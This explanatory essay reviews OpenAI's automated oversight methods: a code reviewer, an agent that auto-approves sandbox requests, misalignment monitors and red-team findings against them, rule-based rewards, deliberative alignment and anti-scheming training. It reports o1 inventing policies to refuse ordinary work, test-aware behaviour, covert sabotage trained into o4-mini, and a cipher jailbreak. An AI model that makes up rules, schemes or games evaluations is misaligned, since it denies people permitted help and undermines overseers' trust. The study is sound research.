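OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its RLHF work. By the end of 2025 it was using a different system to review its own software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the new system. Maja Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, which was built for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run the code, and it automatically checks every code change proposed at OpenAI.

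Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some bug detection to reduce false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth making only if its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed bug would take up 60 minutes of an engineer's time later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with an 80% chance of being right saves an average of 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes. At 20%, the result is 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. Much of the filtering that contractors did by hand for CriticGPT now happens before anyone sees the comments. This saves time, but engineers never see the doubtful comments that would have turned out to be right. When OpenAI uses automated checks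 to train code-writing models, it instead accepts more false alarms to catch more errors.

Authors decide whether to act on the reviewer's comments, and they change their code after 52.7% of them, often with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This suggests that many comments are useful, although authors can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. For changes that Codex wrote entirely, the figure is 46%, compared with 53% for changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that oversight is not weakening much. But the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and these rates don't account for bugs that it misses in both roles. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams might treat a clean review as a guarantee, and call the reviewer "a support tool, not a replacement for careful judgment".

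OpenAI's next system replaced a human decision. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and must ask the user before taking an action outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that answers these requests in the user's place. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval. The second agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

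Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than before. The researchers defend this by arguing that people were not exercising much judgment anyway, since some approved actions they did not understand and others got tired of the requests and turned the restrictions off. The second agent blocked 90.3% of artificial test cases in which Codex went beyond what the user wanted, such as by weakening security settings. The researchers said the system does not guarantee security or protect against a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions.

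People keep a larger role when OpenAI monitors its own agents for signs of misalignment. The trade publication IT Brief UK reported that an earlier version of the monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. Staff from the safety oversight and security response teams reviewed the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts it raised, many of which were caused by OpenAI's deliberate tests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers. The first is a set of probes that read a model's internal activity, and the others are a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an agent that investigates and a further automated investigation. Human responders come after these, so what they can act on depends largely on what those layers pass on.

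Mistakes in the automated layers therefore matter, and *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that outside testers had found several new weaknesses in the system as it stood in July 2026. When the monitor catches something, people still need time to respond. In one incident cited in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

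## Can AI graders applying written rules take over from human labellers?

OpenAI built CriticGPT for work that people find hard to judge. Many judgments in safety training are easier, such as whether an answer apologizes, lectures the user or contains instructions for a crime. But a developer needs thousands of these judgments, all following the same policy, and may change the policy a few months later.

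Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that some of OpenAI's annotators, when rating answers about self-harm, favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting this kind of mistake often means relabelling old data or collecting more, so the researchers gave the grading to a language model. Earlier AI graders had often worked from general guidelines, such as choosing the less harmful response, that didn't define what counts as harmful. Mu and colleagues wanted rules as detailed as the instructions they would give a human annotator.

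### From written rules to a reward

The method starts with a policy that assigns a type of response to each kind of request. A request for malware gets a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A request about ways to harm oneself gets a soft refusal, which also acknowledges how the user feels. The model should comply with everything else, including requests that only look dangerous. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program. Refusing a request that the policy allows is called over-refusal.

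The researchers break the policy into propositions, which are simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A grader model reads the request and the answer and outputs yes or no for each proposition. The method uses the probability of a yes, so the reward reflects the grader's uncertainty.

Mu and colleagues observed that models judge single propositions about an answer more accurately than they rate the answer against a whole policy. But the grader still has to be capable. On answers the researchers had labelled by hand, the largest grader was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%, which is worse than chance. Models trained with weaker graders also refused more harmless requests.

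Rules then rank the possible combinations of propositions. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, the ideal answer apologizes, declines and has no other faults. A refusal with a minor fault of style ranks lower, and an answer with disallowed content ranks last. The method adds this rule-based reward to the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness ratings:

total reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × grader feature)

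Each feature is the probability, according to the grader, that a proposition is true or that the answer belongs in a given rank. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, giving 1 to an ideal answer, 1/3 to one with imperfect style and −1 to disallowed content. Suppose a user asks for malware and the grader is certain how to rank three possible answers. With invented helpfulness scores, the totals are:

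| Answer | Helpfulness score | Rule-based reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief apology and refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Long-winded refusal | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.63 |
| Working malware | 1.0 | −1 | 0 |

The malware has the higher helpfulness score, but the rules reverse the order. However, these weights can lower the malware's score by only two points relative to the ideal refusal. If the malware's helpfulness score were 3.0, its total would be 2.0 and it would rank first.

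In the main experiments, the researchers fitted the weights to examples instead. A model wrote four answers, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, to each of several thousand prompts. The fitting procedure then looked for weights that put the better answer in each pair at least one point ahead:

loss = max(0, 1 + worse answer's total − better answer's total)

The two refusals in the table are only 0.57 apart, so that pair would still have a loss of 0.43. Each type of response has about twenty weights, and fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

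### How the grader compared with human labels

Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a model comparable in size to GPT-4. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from safety ratings by experienced annotators, and the third also learned from rule-based rewards. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Safe answers | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
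|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards have the best combined score, but on the same score the model trained on human labels does worse than a model with no safety training. The score is a harmonic mean that gives equal weight to safety and the avoidance of over-refusal. A developer who considers one set of malware instructions worse than several needless refusals might reasonably choose the model trained on human labels.

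The test was also small, with only 70 of its 353 prompts calling for a refusal. The safety score appears to count answers to the harmless prompts too, which would make every model look safer. A harder test used 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The model with no safety training gave safe answers to only 69% of them, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on human labels and 96.0% for the one trained with rule-based rewards. Those figures come from the method's own grader. Across that grader and two other automated tools, the rule-based model gave unsafe answers to 4–5% of the requests, and the model trained on human labels to about 1% or less.

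Evaluators from the team knew the policy extremely well, which helped them apply it. But they may have shared the rule-writers' view of borderline cases, and outsiders might have disagreed with that view.

The results do not show that the annotators had worse judgment than the grader. The first model trained on their labels refused every harmless request in the researchers' test set because the data had too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests. The researchers added more of these and retrained the model, and the table shows the retrained version. Some of its remaining over-refusal may have the same cause. Rule-based rewards avoid the problem because the grader scores each new answer during reinforcement learning and can penalize needless refusals. A reward model has to extrapolate from its training examples, no matter who labelled them.

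Rule-based rewards can also be combined with human feedback. In a smaller model, adding them to a reward model trained on human safety labels reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points.

### The work left to people

Rule-based rewards replaced most of the safety labelling but not all of the human work. People still have to decide the policy, which Mu and colleagues assume is done before their method begins. The researchers also labelled 518 answers by hand to find and correct mistakes in the grader's instructions. People also supplied the ratings behind the helpfulness score.

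A few hundred labels are enough to detect a grader that can't recognize an apology, but they give less assurance that an automatic system can tell harmless requests from harmful ones. When one sorted the training prompts, human labellers agreed with only 85% of its decisions that the model should comply.

Mistakes like the one with the hotline become easier to correct, because one new rule could stop the grader from rewarding American phone numbers without retraining dozens of annotators. But Mu and colleagues warn that moving safety feedback from people to models reduces human supervision and could magnify the models' biases. They suggest measuring those biases and combining the method with human data.

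OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* repeats the warning, although the company had been using the method in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4. It also notes that rules are harder to write for subjective tasks. A rule can ban slang from an essay, but OpenAI would still rely on human feedback to judge whether the essay is coherent.

### Teaching the model the policy

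A model trained with rule-based rewards is not shown the rules, so it has to learn the policy from its scores. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policy. OpenAI developed the method for reasoning models such as o1, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example of a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules. A user asks o1 for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website, so that the police can't find them. The user writes the request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, compares the request with the policy on helping people break the law, and concludes that the cipher is a trick. It then refuses in one sentence.

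In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained models to reason about a written safety policy before answering. They start with a reasoning model that has had no safety training and give it a prompt with the relevant part of the policy. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer. A grader model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the researchers discard the poor ones.

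They then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. The model has to learn the policy's contents, because it must produce reasoning that cites a policy no longer in the prompt. Finally, they train the model further with reinforcement learning, using the same grader to supply the reward. They avoid rewarding the chain of thought directly at this stage because, as BlueDot Impact's *deliberative alignment* explains, a model penalized for bad reasoning may learn to hide it.

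None of these steps needs a person to write or label answers. Guan and colleagues argue that this will matter more as models improve, because fewer people will be qualified to label their answers. They want to reserve human expertise for evaluation.

OpenAI contrasts deliberative alignment with Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method. In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to produce training labels, but the model trained on those labels does not learn the text of the principles. OpenAI calls deliberative alignment the first method to teach a model its safety rules directly. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to both similarities and differences between the two methods.

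### Safer answers and invented rules

o1 was better than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a chain of thought, at both resisting jailbreaks and avoiding over-refusal. The difference was especially large on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test that scores a model only against the most effective tenth of the attacks on each request. In o1's system card, a report on its safety testing, OpenAI (2024) also gives results for a set of difficult harmful requests. o1 gave safe answers to 92% of them and GPT-4o to 71%.

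The improvement in over-refusal was smaller. On harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, o1 complied 94% of the time and GPT-4o 92%. But on requests that included images, o1 answered 96% of the harmless ones and GPT-4o only 48%, though o1's safety score was three points lower.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of teaching the policy, because o1 had also learned to reason at length about everything else. Mowshowitz adds that the jailbreaks targeted models that don't reason before answering, and he expects new attacks that target the reasoning. Guan and colleagues want to keep using people for evaluation, but an automated grader scored the refusal tests in the system card.

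A model that can reason about rules can also make them up. One user asked o1 for help with a study plan for a university application. In its chain of thought, o1 reasoned that universities warn against using AI to cheat, decided that writing the plan would be "doping", and refused. OpenAI had no such policy. A GPT-4o monitor checked about 100,000 responses from o1-preview, an earlier version, for signs of deception and flagged 91 in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but the monitor was checking for deception, not over-refusal, so it may have missed other cases.

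Mowshowitz thinks the method is very good at getting a model to follow a fixed set of rules, but would be frightened to see it used as the main way of aligning more capable systems. In effect, a model judges its own outputs during training, so an early mistake could become entrenched. People check the results afterwards, but they can only catch problems they can recognize.

### Does the training change the model underneath?

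Some safety training is shallow. The model learns to begin with a refusal, but it will carry on with a harmful answer if an attacker gets it past the first few words. A model that reasons about the policy should be harder to divert. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this on six small, openly available models. They trained each one on policy-based reasoning written by larger reasoning models, using a total of seven larger models across the study.

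The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had first received an unsafe answer received safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers also resembled what the model would have written before the training, with word probabilities and internal activity closer to those of the original model. The training seems to have added a new way of responding without removing the old one.

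Pathmanathan and Huang used this resemblance to choose among the eight answers, picking the one whose internal activity was least like the original model's. On three sets of jailbreaks, this cut the share of successful attacks by an average of 28%, 31% and 35%. Scores fell by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a test of general knowledge, though they describe the loss of general ability as minimal.

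The findings may not carry over to o1. OpenAI's method trains a strong reasoning model on its own reasoning, while the models in this study had at most 14 billion parameters and learned from other models. The researchers also used a single safety classifier to filter the training data, provide the reward and score the final tests, so a mistake in the classifier could affect all three.

### Training against covert behaviour

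OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried the method on a harder problem, scheming. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers used covert actions as a measurable stand-in. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers wrote a short policy that forbids such actions and requires the model to report conflicts to people, then trained the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to reason about the policy.

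Across 26 evaluations that different researchers had built separately from the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The improvement was proportionally smaller in conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, though it was measured differently. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) says that the method reduces covert behaviour but does not eliminate it.

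Part of the improvement may have come from the models realizing that they were being tested. The researchers report in a LessWrong post that o4-mini mentioned being tested in 0.9% of its chains of thought before the training and 5.5% afterwards, while o3 went from 2.3% to 4.5%. Covert actions became less common when the researchers inserted a thought such as "This might be an alignment test", and more common when they removed such thoughts. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

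The researchers looked for the models' motives in their chains of thought. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that the fine-tuning stage had shaped this reasoning, although reinforcement learning rewarded only outcomes. After fine-tuning, a chain of thought that quotes the policy is therefore weaker evidence that the model acted because of the policy.

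In a separate experiment, the researchers trained o4-mini to covertly sabotage GPT-5 and then gave o4-mini the anti-scheming training. This suppressed most of the sabotage, but when they probed further, they found cases where the model still pursued the goal. The test could have been harder, because they had not trained the model to resist having its goal removed.

One of the study's authors, answering questions under the post, was "very unenthusiastic about attempts to salvage this particular approach". The author thought that covert actions researchers can detect were the easy part of the problem, and that the method did not fully solve even that part. The author also opposed adding a line to the written policy after each new failure, but expected developers to do it anyway. Combined with models' growing ability to recognize tests, these additions could reduce measured misbehaviour to zero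 without fixing its cause.
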